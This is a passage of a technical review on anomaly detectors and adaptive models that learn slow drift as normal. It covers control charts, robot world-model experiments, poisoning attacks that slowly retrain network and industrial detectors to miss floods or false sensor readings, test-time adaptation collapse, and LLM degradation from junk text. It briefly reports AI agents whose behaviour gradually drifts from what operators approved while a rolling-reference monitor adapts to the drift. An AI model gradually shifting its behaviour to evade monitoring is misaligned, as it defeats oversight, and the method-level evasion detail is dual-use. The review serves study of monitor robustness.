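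The safeguard based on false alarms fails for a similar reason. It works against an attacker because the centre moves away from the harmless data, which the detector then begins to reject. In a general decline, the centre and the data move together, so there are few extra alarms. In the latency example, the alarm rate rises from about 0.15% of readings to 0.7%. That difference would be easy to measure with a reading every second, provided the readings varied independently, but with one reading a day it amounts to about four extra alarms in two years. A monitor that retunes its threshold to hold the alarm rate steady, like the one in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, would remove even this small increase.

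How far a baseline can move therefore depends on how many machines share it and how many of them are getting worse. Suppose 100 servers share one baseline and ten of them slow down. Even if the readings from those ten behaved like an optimal attack, they could move the baseline by only a ninth of the alarm limit on average. Readings from the other 90 keep the baseline close to where it was, so the alarm catches the slow servers soon after they pass the original limit. If all 100 servers slow down together because of a shared network fault, there are no healthy readings to keep the baseline from moving. A pump with its own baseline has this problem from the start, because all of its readings come from the machine that is wearing out.

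Sharing a baseline also has a drawback, since healthy machines may differ in what is normal for them. A wider limit can accommodate those differences, but it also lets each machine deteriorate further before the alarm goes off.

### Memory against adaptation

Unlimited memory makes a baseline much harder to move, but a window lets it adjust more readily when conditions change. Kloft and Laskov write that remembering every point "essentially defeats the main purpose of an online algorithm", which is to make such adjustments. The latency monitor shows how much adjustment is lost without a window. Suppose the server has run steadily for two years. Then either latency starts to rise by 0.05 ms a day, or the company moves the server to a more distant building, which adds a harmless and permanent 20 ms.

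| Baseline | Slow rise: typical gap reaches 6 ms | Harmless jump: typical gap falls below 6 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Running average with *a* = 0.05 | Never | After 24 days |
| Average of all readings so far | Day 130 | After about 4.7 years |
| Frozen at the starting level | Day 120 | Never |

Averaging all readings detects the slow rise almost as quickly as a frozen baseline does, but after the move it produces nearly five years of false alarms. (Models that keep training on new data face a related choice between replacing old data and accumulating it.)

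The table assumes that the software learns from every reading. A detector can instead ignore the readings it flags, as Kloft and Laskov's does, which is a sensible defence against sudden faults but does very little about gradual ones. Such a detector would not adapt to the 20 ms jump, because it would flag nearly every new reading. It would still absorb the slow rise, because it would accept almost every reading along the way.

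There is a general theory of how long a learner's memory should be. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, consider a learner that fits a rule to its most recent *r* examples while the data change by at most Δ per step. Using more examples reduces the statistical error, which comes from chance and is proportional to √(*d*/*r*), where *d* measures how complex the permitted rules are. But it also brings in older data, and the resulting drift error can grow in proportion to *r*Δ. The total error is smallest when *r* is proportional to (*d*/Δ²)^(1/3), and is then proportional to (*d*Δ)^(1/3). If the drift becomes eight times slower, the best *r* is four times as large and the error halves.

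Earlier methods required knowing Δ in advance, which is seldom realistic. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm starts with the latest example and keeps doubling the window until the estimates from the last *r* and the last 2*r* examples differ by more than chance would explain. Up to a constant factor, the result is as accurate as if the best window for their error bound had been known in advance.

In this theory, success means accuracy under present conditions, so a learner that discards data from the healthy period at the right time has succeeded, even if conditions have been getting worse throughout.

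However, the doubling test suggests a way to detect a slow trend. When the algorithm stops because two windows disagree, the data have very likely drifted. The latency trend is nearly invisible when the software compares one reading with a recent average, but it is obvious over longer periods. After two years, the average of the last 365 readings is about 9 ms higher than the average of the last 730, while chance variation in a yearly average is only about 0.1 ms. An operator can make this comparison in a second, but only if the old readings have been saved, because a running average stores only one number.

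Designers who choose *a* for forecasting accuracy may overlook its effect on detection. On a series of 99 observations, Nau found that values of *a* from 0.2 to 0.5 gave about equally good forecasts, with typical errors of 98 to 101 units. But the critical speed is *k*σ*a*, so raising *a* from 0.2 to 0.5 makes the fastest undetected trend about 2.5 times as fast. Nau interprets *a* as the fraction of each forecast error that the forecaster attributes to a real change in level rather than a one-off, so setting *a* to 0.5 means deciding in advance to treat half of every deviation as a new normal.

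### Compromises between a fixed and a moving baseline

Engineers who monitor factory processes have studied for decades whether to keep a baseline fixed or continually update it. Their standard tool is the control chart, which sounds an alarm when a measurement falls outside limits calculated from an initial healthy sample. Zago and Capizzi (2023), in *Alternative parameter learning schemes for monitoring process stability*, describe this choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. Limits from a small initial sample are imprecise, and updating makes them more precise but can bias them with faulty data. Charts that update continually are known to be poor at detecting small, early shifts. Zago and Capizzi's compromise makes updates less likely when the process appears to have shifted, and it improved detection of these shifts in simulations.

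Another cautious rule adds the readings since the last update to the baseline only once they look sufficiently normal. Huberts, Goedhart and Does tested this rule in *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning* (2022), using simulated charts that started with 50 healthy readings. When the process average had shifted by half a standard deviation, more than 60% of charts of the simplest type absorbed shifted readings into the baseline before sounding an alarm. The latency trend produces a gap of the same size, 1 ms against a standard deviation of 2 ms, so this kind of rule would probably absorb it too.

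Huberts and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that updating with shifted readings could improve detection. The simplest charts did best with the settings that updated most readily, whatever the size of the shift. An estimate from 50 readings is so imprecise that more data can help even when they are slightly contaminated. This favours moving baselines, especially for a new machine with a short history. But the simulated process shifted once and then stayed at its new level. If the process keeps drifting, each update adds data that are more contaminated than the last.

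Another compromise is to pull the baseline constantly toward a fixed point. Bose and colleagues treat this technique, called regularisation, as a defence against poisoning, and their introductory example is a running average that shrinks slightly toward zero at every step. For the latency monitor, the fixed point could be the level in the first healthy month. If the pull toward it is a quarter as strong as the pull toward new readings, the baseline follows only 80% of any lasting rise. The other 20% adds to the gap, which reaches 6 ms after about 18 months, when latency has risen by roughly 27 ms. That is late, but without the pull the gap would never reach 6 ms. However, the monitor can no longer adapt fully to a harmless change. The 20 ms move to another building would leave a permanent gap of 4 ms, which is within the limit but close enough to it for noise to cause frequent false alarms.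 After any harmless jump of more than 30 ms, the typical reading would stay above the limit until someone chose a new fixed point.

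## Experiments on anomaly detectors under slow change

Researchers can use simple algebra to calculate the slowest trend that a running-average detector will catch. Detectors built on neural networks are too complicated for that, so researchers find the limit by experiment. They add a known fault to clean data, make it grow at different speeds, and count the alarms. Few of these experiments use ordinary faults, and much of the evidence comes from computer security, where an attacker makes the change slow on purpose.

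### Four simulated robots

The most direct experiment, by Hong in March 2026, used four simulated robots that had already learned to move: the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the four-legged Ant and the one-legged Hopper. For each robot, Hong trained a neural network, called a world model, to predict the robot's next state from its current state and action. The detectors monitored the squared difference between this prediction and the next observation.

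Each run lasted 1,000 steps. The first 300 were clean and supplied the baseline. Hong then added an offset to the robot's velocity readings and increased it at a constant rate. At an intensity setting of 0.001, the offset grew by 0.001 per step and reached 0.7 by the end. Hong tried 16 settings, from 0.0001 to 0.5, with 80 runs for each combination of robot, detector and setting.

The detectors fell into three families. One smoothed the prediction error and raised an alarm if it stayed well above the baseline for several steps in a row. Another checked whether the error had become more variable. The third compared recent errors, without smoothing, with the largest 5% or 1% of baseline errors.

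In most cases, the detectors missed nearly all drift below a threshold speed and caught nearly all drift slightly above it. The table gives the range of this threshold for the smoothing detector, which Hong tested at nine levels of strictness.

| Robot | Usual prediction error | Threshold setting | Offset by step 1,000 at that setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003 to 0.004 | 0.21 to 2.8 |
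| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003 to 0.003 | 0.21 to 2.1 |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.07 to 0.7 |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007 to 0.012 | 4.9 to 8.4, if it stayed upright |

Hopper had by far the most accurate world model and the highest threshold, so a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how slow a drift must be to go undetected. For any one robot, a simple formula based on the detector's strictness explained 78% to 97% of the variation in the threshold, but a single formula for all four robots explained only 45%. An operator would therefore have to measure the threshold separately for each kind of machine.

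Hong also trained world models of three sizes. On HalfCheetah, the usual error was 0.254 for the smallest model and 0.145 for the largest, but the thresholds hardly changed. Hong attributes this to the smoothing detector, which divides the error by its normal variation, so a model with less noise gets a proportionately tighter limit. This explanation holds only if the errors caused by drift shrink by the same proportion, which Hong assumes. The gain in accuracy was also less than twofold, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in the threshold.

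The threshold is less clear for Walker2d, where detectors raised an alarm in 12% to 44% of runs with almost no drift. After Hong corrected for this, the threshold was about 0.002 however strict the detector was. The correction treats the lowest setting, 0.0001, as no drift. For Ant, 0.0001 is also the bottom of the threshold range, so some alarms that Hong counts as false there may have been real detections.

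### Lost in noise or learned as normal

Nothing in Hong's experiment adapted, so the slow drift was hidden by noise rather than learned. Hong nonetheless describes drift below the threshold as "absorbed as normal variation", and Atarmla cites the result as an example of how adaptive monitors fail.

In a longer run, a moving baseline can follow a slow trend forever, but the offset from a frozen baseline keeps growing and should eventually become obvious. The most sensitive HalfCheetah detectors caught drift that reached about 0.21 by the end of the run. At a third of that speed, the offset would reach 0.21 after 2,100 steps of drift instead of 700. Hong's threshold therefore partly results from ending every run at step 1,000, and it is not a speed below which drift stays hidden indefinitely.

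*From Admission to Invariants* (2026) tests monitors on AI agents whose behaviour gradually departs from what their operators approved. When the agents' use of tools or context drifted, an anomaly detector with a rolling reference learned the drift, becoming less sensitive as the reference adapted. Running that test for longer would not help, because the reference would keep following the agents.

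### Drift that comes and goes

In another set of runs, Hong made the offset swing back and forth every 100 steps instead of growing. Detection rates were indistinguishable from zero at every setting, and Hong concludes that this kind of monitoring is inherently unable to detect periodic drift.

The comparison between growing and swinging drift is unfair because the same setting produces disturbances of very different sizes. At 0.01, the growing offset reaches 7 by the end of the run, while the swinging one never exceeds 0.01. Hong reports that on HalfCheetah the growing drift raised the power of the error signal to about 202 times its usual level, while the swinging drift left it at 0.8 times. This gap is unsurprising when one disturbance ends up 700 times as large as the other.

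The two kinds of drift are better compared at the same peak size. At its highest setting, 0.5, swinging drift peaks at the offset that growing drift reaches with a setting of about 0.0007. The strictest HalfCheetah detectors have a threshold of 0.004, so they would also miss growing drift of that size, and their failure to detect swinging drift is not evidence that its shape matters. However, some detectors did catch growing drift at settings below 0.0007, and Hong reports that no detector caught swinging drift even at 0.5. Shape therefore probably does matter for the more sensitive detectors, but much less than the headline result suggests.

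Hong's proposed mechanism, that positive and negative offsets cancel over each cycle, is also doubtful, because the detectors use squared errors, which are never negative and so can't cancel this way. The detection rate on Walker2d can't literally have been zero either, since there were many false alarms. Hong's result makes sense there only if it means that swinging drift added nothing to the usual rate of alarms.

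### A robot that falls before the alarm

Hopper often fell over before any detector responded. At a setting of 0.05, it fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, and no detector raised an alarm. Hong estimates that the detectors needed about 50 steps of drifting data. The result held for every detector type and world model size.

Part of this is because Hopper is unstable. It fell in about half of the runs even with almost no drift, and in more than 99% of runs at nearly all settings. The failure also differs in kind from the worn pump's, because the drift here was too fast for the detectors, which wait for several bad readings to avoid false alarms. An operator who wants to catch both kinds of failure may need a quick alarm for large errors and a slow one that compares long periods.

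Hopper is an exception to another of Hong's claims, that the detection rate follows the same S-shaped curve for every robot. Its detection threshold is a drift rate between 0.007 and 0.012, yet no detector fired at the faster rate of 0.05. The detection rate must rise, drop and then rise again as drift gets faster, because at intermediate drift rates the robot falls over before a detector can fire.

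In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared slow and sudden versions of the same fault on a simulated lunar lander. They fitted eight detectors to 30 clean flights, then left them unchanged. The fault exaggerated the lander's movements, either all at once or increasingly over 200 steps. They scored each detector by how often it rated a reading from a faulty flight as more anomalous than one from the same moment in a clean flight, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best detector scored 0.927 on the sudden fault and 0.869 on the gradual one. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since the score includes the first steps of the gradual fault, when there is hardly anything to detect. A detector that is never updated can evidently detect a gradual fault quite well if the fault becomes large enough.

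Both studies had poor results with CUSUM, a classic method for finding small, lasting changes by adding up deviations from the baseline. In Hong's tests, it raised an alarm in more than 95% of runs without drift. Hong attributes this to prediction errors that wander even when nothing is wrong, and calls the method fundamentally unsuited to world models. Mittag and colleagues expected CUSUM to have an advantage on gradual drift, but its average score across nine kinds of fault was 0.495, no better than chance, though that average includes faults for which nobody would choose CUSUM. Neither result rules out that a version with more tolerance for normal wandering could work, but it would also be slower to detect a real trend.

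### Slow attacks on network traffic

Security researchers were studying gradual change in detectors well before this. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) used data from Abilene, an American backbone network with 12 sites. The detector used principal component analysis to learn the main patterns in a week of traffic, then flagged traffic that didn't fit them. The researchers simulated an attacker who controls one site and wants to flood part of the network the following week undetected.

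With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of these floods. When the attacker added an average of 4% more traffic to the affected links during the training week, the miss rate doubled. With 10% more traffic, it rose to 24%. The extra traffic made that route look naturally variable, so a later flood stood out less. Using more components did not protect the detector.

Rubinstein and colleagues also tested a slower version, which they named after the boiling frog story. The added traffic grew by 5% a week for three weeks, after which the attacker had a 50% chance of escaping detection. If the growth compounded, traffic ended up about 16% higher, so this attack was larger as well as slower than the one with a 24% chance of escaping detection. Comparing the two therefore can't show how much the slow pace contributed. The result does show that weekly retraining can teach a detector to accept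 a substantial change when no single week's increase is large.

### Why industrial detectors seemed to resist

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, obtained nearly the opposite result with neural networks, using recordings from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. Their detector learned the relationships between sensor readings, such as the flow into a tank and the tank's water level. They assumed that the operator regularly retrains the detector on data that caused no alarm, and that the attacker knows everything about the detector but controls only one sensor. An attacker might want the detector to accept a false report that a full tank is nearly empty, so that the plant keeps filling it.

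Kravchik and Shabtai found the ten suitable attacks in the recordings too large to hide at full size, so they tried weaker versions, and four of these got through. Three of the four failed once the detector monitored two more related sensors. The fourth needed no manipulation of the training data because the weakened attack was already below the alarm limit, and halving the limit stopped it.

They offer two explanations. The first is that the laws of physics connect the sensors in a plant, so a false reading conflicts with the true ones around it. Network traffic has fewer such constraints, since a site can send more data without contradicting anything else. The second is that their neural network was small. It had enough capacity to learn how the plant normally behaved but little more, so training it to accept a false reading tended to cause errors on normal data, which set off alarms.

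But Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) found this resistance weaker than it had seemed. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, they returned to the same water plant and hid most of the attacks they tried. One of their two methods hid all seven attacks when the detector examined very short stretches of data, and six when it examined longer ones. They also succeeded with all four attacks on a simulated chemical plant. Three raised no alarms, and the fourth raised them just before the plant shut down, too late to be useful.

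Two of the water plant attacks succeeded even though the detector monitored the same four sensors that had blocked the attack in 2020. Physical connections between sensors are therefore a weaker defence than the first study suggested. The two studies differed in how they simulated the attacks and how they retrained the detector, so it is unclear which change made the attacks succeed.

Gradual attacks were the easiest to hide at the standard alarm limit. In two of the seven attacks, the false water level changed by only a millimetre a second, which barely raised the detector's error. With the limit halved, one of these two failed unless the detector used very short stretches of data. This agrees with the theory for running averages, in which a trend must be slower to escape a tighter limit. Kravchik and colleagues found that the limit could fall to a quarter of its standard value without causing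 false alarms on the plant's data, so much of the weakness came from a loose setting that an operator could correct.

Another experiment ran two detectors side by side, one on short stretches of data and one on long stretches, with an alarm from either counting as a detection. On artificial signals, the attacker needed 62 batches of false data to hide a larger attack from the pair, compared with 8 and 5 for the detectors separately.

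### When more false data backfires

In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot studied a two-part malware filter. A classifier labels each new program as malicious or harmless, and a drift detector sends the 500 programs that look least like the training data to a person for inspection. Malware gets through only if the classifier labels it harmless and the drift detector does not send it for inspection.

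Adding more poisoned examples to a classifier's training data usually helps an attacker, but against the combined filter it could make the attack less successful. One of the drift detectors represents each program as a point in a small space and measures its distance from the centre of the harmless group. There isn't enough room near the centre for many different poisoned examples, so the detector learns to place them further out, where they look unusual. Larger changes to the malware could backfire for a similar reason.

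A second drift detector measured distance from a dividing line instead of from a centre, so a program could be far from typical harmless software and still count as normal if it was well on the harmless side of the line. The outcome of an attack therefore depends on how the detector defines "unusual", and the outcome of ordinary drift presumably does too. But Yang and colleagues retrained their models only once and used new programs from a single month, so their results don't cover a decline over many updates.

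### Routine retraining on IT data

These attacks exploit retraining, but a detector that is never retrained can become useless. *Adaptive Gaussian Mixture Models-based Anomaly Detection for under-constrained Cable-Driven Parallel Robots* (2025) tested detectors on robots that hang from cables. Without updates, two of the detectors recognised only about half of normal operation as normal. The adaptive method averaged 95.4%. It updated during calm periods, and the anomalies were bursts of wind, which are easy to separate from slow drift.

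*Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of retraining anomaly detectors, using 67 records of internet traffic at Yahoo and 17 records from Amazon servers. The researchers trained each detector on the first half of a record and tested it on the second half. Some detectors retrained on a fixed schedule (blind retraining), weekly for the Yahoo data and daily for the Amazon data. Others retrained only when a separate tool reported that the data had changed (informed retraining). Detectors retrained on either all the data so far or a sliding window of recent data.

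The table gives F1 scores for a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal data.

| Retraining | Internet traffic | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Full history, blind | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Full history, informed | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Sliding window, blind | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Sliding window, informed | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Retraining helped this detector, and blind retraining on a sliding window helped it most. The researchers suspect that informed retraining did worse because the tool missed some of the changes. But a sliding window lowered the score of another detector, which looks for unusual frequencies in the data, from 0.25 to 0.19 on the internet traffic, possibly because that detector needs long records.

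The scores in this table favour the pump monitor's policy of relearning "normal" every week from recent data, but they don't measure how that policy handles slow deterioration. The longest record covers 61 days, and the labelled anomalies are single points or short runs. A detector that learned a slow decline as normal would not score lower, and might score higher because it would raise fewer false alarms. *MORA* (2026) notes that many methods adapt to drift or suppress it without separating it from true anomalies. Kloft and Laskov's bounds favour using the full history, because new data changes a detector less when its memory is longer.

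Informed retraining might have an advantage that the test could not measure. If a decline is too slow to trigger retraining, the old model stays in place as a fixed reference. That protection ends when something else triggers an update, such as a harmless jump in traffic. The detector then learns the accumulated decline all at once.

### From attacks to ordinary wear

A successful attack shows that a retraining detector can learn to treat a harmful state as normal from data that never sets off its alarm. Retraining works the same way whether or not the data was planted, so wear that produced the same readings would have the same effect. But the 24% and 50% miss rates on Abilene don't estimate how often a detector would miss a failing machine, because attackers, unlike wear, tailor their data to a particular detector. When Kravchik and colleagues used false data prepared for one type of neural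 network against another type, the attack failed in all 70 configurations they tried.

A detector that resists attacks will not necessarily resist wear, because the attackers worked under restrictions that don't apply to wear. In the plant experiments, they controlled one sensor and had to avoid causing false alarms on normal data. Wear can affect every sensor connected to the worn part, and the readings agree with one another because they are all accurate. After enough retraining on a worn machine, there may also be no healthy data left on which the detector could raise false alarms.

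Attackers also have limited time. Kravchik and colleagues found that, on artificial signals, unlimited time would let them hide almost any attack that the network's output range allowed. In a real plant, they add, a human operator would be more likely to notice a long attack, and normal drift would undo its effects. A bearing, by contrast, can wear for years, and the drift is part of the damage itself.

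The experiments differ in what they count as a failure, too. On Abilene, the slow increase in traffic only prepared for a sudden flood, and the researchers measured whether the detector missed that flood. A detector could catch every flood and still never report a slow decline. The plant experiments also avoided some natural drift. Kravchik and Shabtai left out five sensor attacks because the sensors' statistics had changed between the training and test recordings, which made the sensors hard to model.

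A more direct test would keep retraining a detector on data from a machine as engineers run it until it breaks. Suitable recordings exist. *TPA-AD* (2026) uses six bearings from a collection of 15 that ran from healthy to failed, and checks whether a detector's score rises as they wear. But it trains only on readings from early in each bearing's life, so its baseline stays fixed. Martin-del-Campo and Sandin kept their monitor learning while a bearing failed, and found that the speed at which the learned patterns changed gave a warning. Researchers could repeat the comparison by Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues on recordings like these, counting the slow decline itself as the fault, to measure how much wear each retraining schedule causes the detector to miss.

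## Experiments on models that keep training on what they meet

An anomaly detector only has to learn what normal data look like, but a classifier or language model has to produce answers, and after deployment it rarely receives the correct ones to learn from. If it keeps training, it has to use its own predictions or incoming text. This often helps at first, but it can also ruin the model even when its environment is not getting worse.

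### How a model adapts without labels

Test-time adaptation usually starts with an image classifier that has already learned from labelled pictures. The best-known method, Tent, then repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a batch of new pictures, typically 64, and gives every possible class a probability.
2. The software computes the entropy of each prediction, −Σ *p* ln *p*. This is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes and zero when it puts everything on one.
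3. The software slightly changes some of the model's weights so that the average entropy falls.
4. It keeps the change and moves on to the next batch.

Suppose the model gives a foggy picture a 60% chance of showing a lorry and a 40% chance of showing a bus. The entropy is 0.67. At 90% and 10% it would be 0.33, so the update pushes the model in that direction. If the picture shows a lorry, the model has learned something about lorries in fog. If it shows a bus, the model has become surer of a mistake. The same weights process every picture, so it is now also more likely to get the next bus wrong. (Other methods treat the model's top guess as the correct label and train on that, with much the same risk.)

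The method works while most guesses are right, but the training goal doesn't measure whether they are. A model that answered "lorry" to every picture with complete certainty would have an entropy of zero, the best possible score. Models end up close to this. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) describe the usual end state as a model that predicts only a few classes whatever the input.

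*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the process in a model with only two inputs. One direction in the data separated two classes, and most of the added noise lay almost at right angles to it. With moderate noise, Tent reached high accuracy and stayed there. With stronger noise, accuracy rose at first, but the updates then moved the model past the best setting, because relying on the noise let it make even more confident predictions.

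### A test long enough to show the collapse

Researchers already knew that Tent's performance could decline over time and had designed several methods to prevent this. Press and colleagues suspected that the usual tests were too short to show whether these methods worked. They built a benchmark called Continuously Changing Corruptions, in which every picture has two kinds of damage, such as blur and snow. From one picture to the next, one kind fades as the other grows, then a third replaces the first, and so on for 7.5 million pictures, ten times as many as in the earlier standard test.

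They also held the difficulty steady by measuring a frozen model's accuracy under each combination of damage, then choosing a path along which that accuracy stayed near 34%, 17% or 2%, depending on the difficulty level. The table gives average accuracy in percent over whole runs.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA (restores 0.1% of the weights at every step) | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
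| ETA (skips uncertain and repetitive pictures) | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA (ETA plus a pull toward the original weights) | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| ETA with a full reset every 1,000 steps | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Press and colleagues conclude that every leading method except EATA eventually did worse than a frozen model, one that never adapts. A much simpler technique also stayed above the frozen model at every level, scoring 42.6%, 27.9% and 6.8%. It recalculates the average and spread of the network's internal signals for each batch but trains nothing. With a vision transformer, a different kind of network, EATA scored 38.5% at the medium level, below the frozen model's 42.0%.

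The pictures never became harder for the frozen model, so these declines came from the models' continued training, not from the environment. With the worn pump, by contrast, the monitor worked as designed and learned a real decline as normal. Damage from continued training may be worse for an operator, because it can happen when conditions are changing but not getting worse.

Resetting the model to its saved original weights matched or beat the earlier methods in most of the tests. It works because ETA, the underlying adaptation method, improves accuracy quickly and loses it slowly. On pictures with a single kind of damage, accuracy peaked after about 200 steps, so a model reset every 1,000 steps stays near its peak most of the time. Changing the interval between 500 and 2,000 steps hardly affected the results. A reset limits how long errors can build up but does not prevent them. With one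 of nine networks, at the hard level, the resetting model scored 8.0%, below the frozen model's 9.3%.

Adapting models don't always collapse. On a dataset of small pictures with only ten classes, Tent still worked after 100 million pictures. ETA had looked stable in the earlier standard test, which used only 750,000 pictures. Success in a short or easy test is therefore weak evidence that an adapting model will keep working.

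### Choosing when to reset

A fixed schedule resets healthy models along with failing ones. Lim and colleagues compared accuracy in the ten batches before and after each periodic reset. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.6 percentage points, while the helpful ones raised it by an average of 4.3. The model took an average of 214 batches to recover from a harmful reset.

Their alternative resets layers of the model when its predictions crowd into a few classes. For each batch, the software averages the model's raw scores for each class, turns the averages into probabilities and measures how concentrated these are. If the result is higher than a moving average of earlier batches, it triggers a reset. The reset begins with the layers nearest the output, where earlier research suggests the damage starts, and reaches further back the more the result exceeds the moving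 average. An extra term in the training then pulls the weights that mattered most in earlier conditions toward their past values.

Lim and colleagues added this reset scheme to ROID, a recent method that keeps blending the original weights into the adapted ones. At the hard level of the same benchmark, accuracy was 12.5% with no resets, 15.4% with periodic resets and 22.2% with the new scheme. At the easier levels, the new scheme gained 1.5 and 2.3 points over no resets, while periodic resets slightly lowered accuracy. Resetting only part of the model seems to matter at least as much as the timing. In one set of runs, hard-level accuracy fell from 21.4% to 16.0% when every reset was complete, and to 17.2% when resets followed a fixed schedule. Lim and colleagues also reran the older methods, and EATA, the only one that had held up in 2023, scored 0.8% at the hard level, below the frozen model's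 1.3%.

The trigger can detect a steady rise in concentration even though its own baseline moves. The moving average lags behind the rise, and because the trigger has no tolerance margin, even a small gap is enough for a reset. This would make an ordinary alarm impractical, since it would go off constantly. Here a false alarm does little harm, and Lim and colleagues found that accepting more of them improved accuracy.

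The drawback is that an operator can learn very little from a reset and cannot use it to identify what went wrong. If a wildlife camera photographs mostly deer in winter, most of the model's predictions will fall into one class even if the model is working properly. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can distinguish this from a collapse without labels, and they design the method to keep the model useful without making that distinction.

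### When following slow change works

*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) provides the best argument for letting a model keep training as its data changes. It studies gradual self-training, in which a model labels a batch of slightly changed data, a new model trains on those labels, and the process repeats.

Suppose a sensor reads 2 on sound pumps and 8 on faulty ones, and the software calls anything above 5 faulty. The sensor then starts to lose one unit a month. After the first month the readings are 1 and 7, so the old limit still labels every pump correctly, and the software can use those labels to move the limit to 4, halfway between the two groups. After four months of such updates, the readings are −2 and 4 and the limit is 1. If the software had skipped the updates in the first three months, it would still be using the limit of 5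 in the fourth, and it would call every pump sound and learn from those labels. Monthly updates work because the readings shift by only one unit between updates, which is less than the three units separating each group from the limit.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on American high-school portraits from a collection like the one Iovine and colleagues used. They trained a network to label students as male or female using 2,000 portraits taken up to 1935, then tested it on portraits from 1969 to 1973. They also used handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees.

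| Method | Portraits | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75% | 32% |
| Self-training on the final data only | 77% | 33% |
| Self-training on all the unlabelled data at once | 79% | 38% |
| Gradual self-training | 84% | 88% |

For gradual self-training to help, each item must change a little at a time. In another test, the share of digits already rotated by 55 to 60 degrees grew from batch to batch, but the digits themselves did not rotate slowly. Gradual self-training scored 33.5%, no better than self-training in one large jump.

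Errors can build up even when every step is small. Write α₀ for the model's initial loss, a score from 0 to 1 that is never lower than its error rate. Leaving aside the error from having limited data, Kumar and colleagues prove that after *T* steps

loss ≤ β^(*T*+1) α₀, where β = 2/(1 − *r*)

and *r* is the size of each step as a fraction of the margin. With steps of half the margin, β is 4. A model that starts with a loss of 0.1% then has a guarantee of about 26% after three steps and no useful guarantee after four. This is not just a weakness of the proof. They construct a case in which the same starting loss reaches 50% within 20 steps, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

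Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a much tighter bound under different assumptions. It limits the final error to the initial error plus terms that grow roughly as *T*Δ + *T*/√*n*, where *T* is the number of steps, Δ is the average distance between successive batches and *n* is the number of examples in each batch. Dividing the same total distance into more steps leaves *T*Δ unchanged but adds sampling error at each step, so there is a best number of steps. The bound still grows with the total distance, however slowly the data shifts, so a model that has followed its data for ten years can have a weaker guarantee than one that has done so for a month.

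The same procedure hides faults if the pumps change instead of the sensor. If wear raises every reading by one unit a month, the limit rises too. After six months, the software classifies a pump with a reading of 8 as sound, although a faulty pump had that reading at the start.

The theory excludes some of these cases by assumption. Kumar and colleagues assume that class proportions stay fixed, which would not hold in a fleet where more and more pumps are faulty. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) assumes that the relation between input and correct answer never changes.

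### Language models and low-quality text

Language models can keep training on new web text, which gives them a training target other than their own guesses. Whether this helps depends on the text. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued training four models on posts from Twitter/X. In their main comparison, "junk" posts had fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) and more than 500 likes, replies and shares. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no likes, replies or shares. Each model then had the same brief training in following instructions.

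The table gives scores for one of them, Llama 3 8B Instruct, at different shares of junk. Higher scores are better on the first two measures and worse on the third.

| Training posts | Science questions, reasoning step by step | Finding information in long texts | Risk score on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| 0% junk | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
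| 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% junk | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

On one of the long-text tasks, which asks for the most common words, the score fell from 83.7 with no junk in the training data to 52.3 with all junk. Much of the damage to reasoning consisted of answering without thinking first. The control posts also did some harm, so comparing the all-junk model with the original overstates the effect of junk.

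With 20% junk in the training data, scores on the first two measures fell by less than one point. A feed that slowly filled with junk might therefore do little visible damage at first. But each row is a separate training run from the same starting model, so the experiment measures the effect of the share of junk, not of a gradual decline. The results also depend on how junk is defined. When Xing and colleagues used another model to sort posts by quality, the model trained on 80% junk did as well on the science questions as the one trained on none, and only pure junk lowered the score.

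They then tried to repair the all-junk model. Even after ten times as much instruction training, using almost five times as many tokens as the junk, the best repaired models remained 17.3 points behind the original on the science questions and 9 points behind on long texts. This is fairly strong evidence that ordinary further training won't quickly undo the damage, although the amounts of clean text were tiny for language models. A developer who had saved the original weights could reverse all the damage by restoring them.

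### Replacing old data or adding to it

As models produce more of the web's content, new models increasingly train on the output of older ones. This can make the new models worse, which researchers call "model collapse". The outcome depends heavily on what happens to the original data.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories, with each model generating a new set of stories to train the next. Each generation predicted real stories less well when the new stories replaced the old ones, but later generations did as well as the first or better when the new stories were added to the old ones. Equally large sets made up only of generated stories still led to decline, though more slowly, so the larger quantity of data was not the main reason for the difference.

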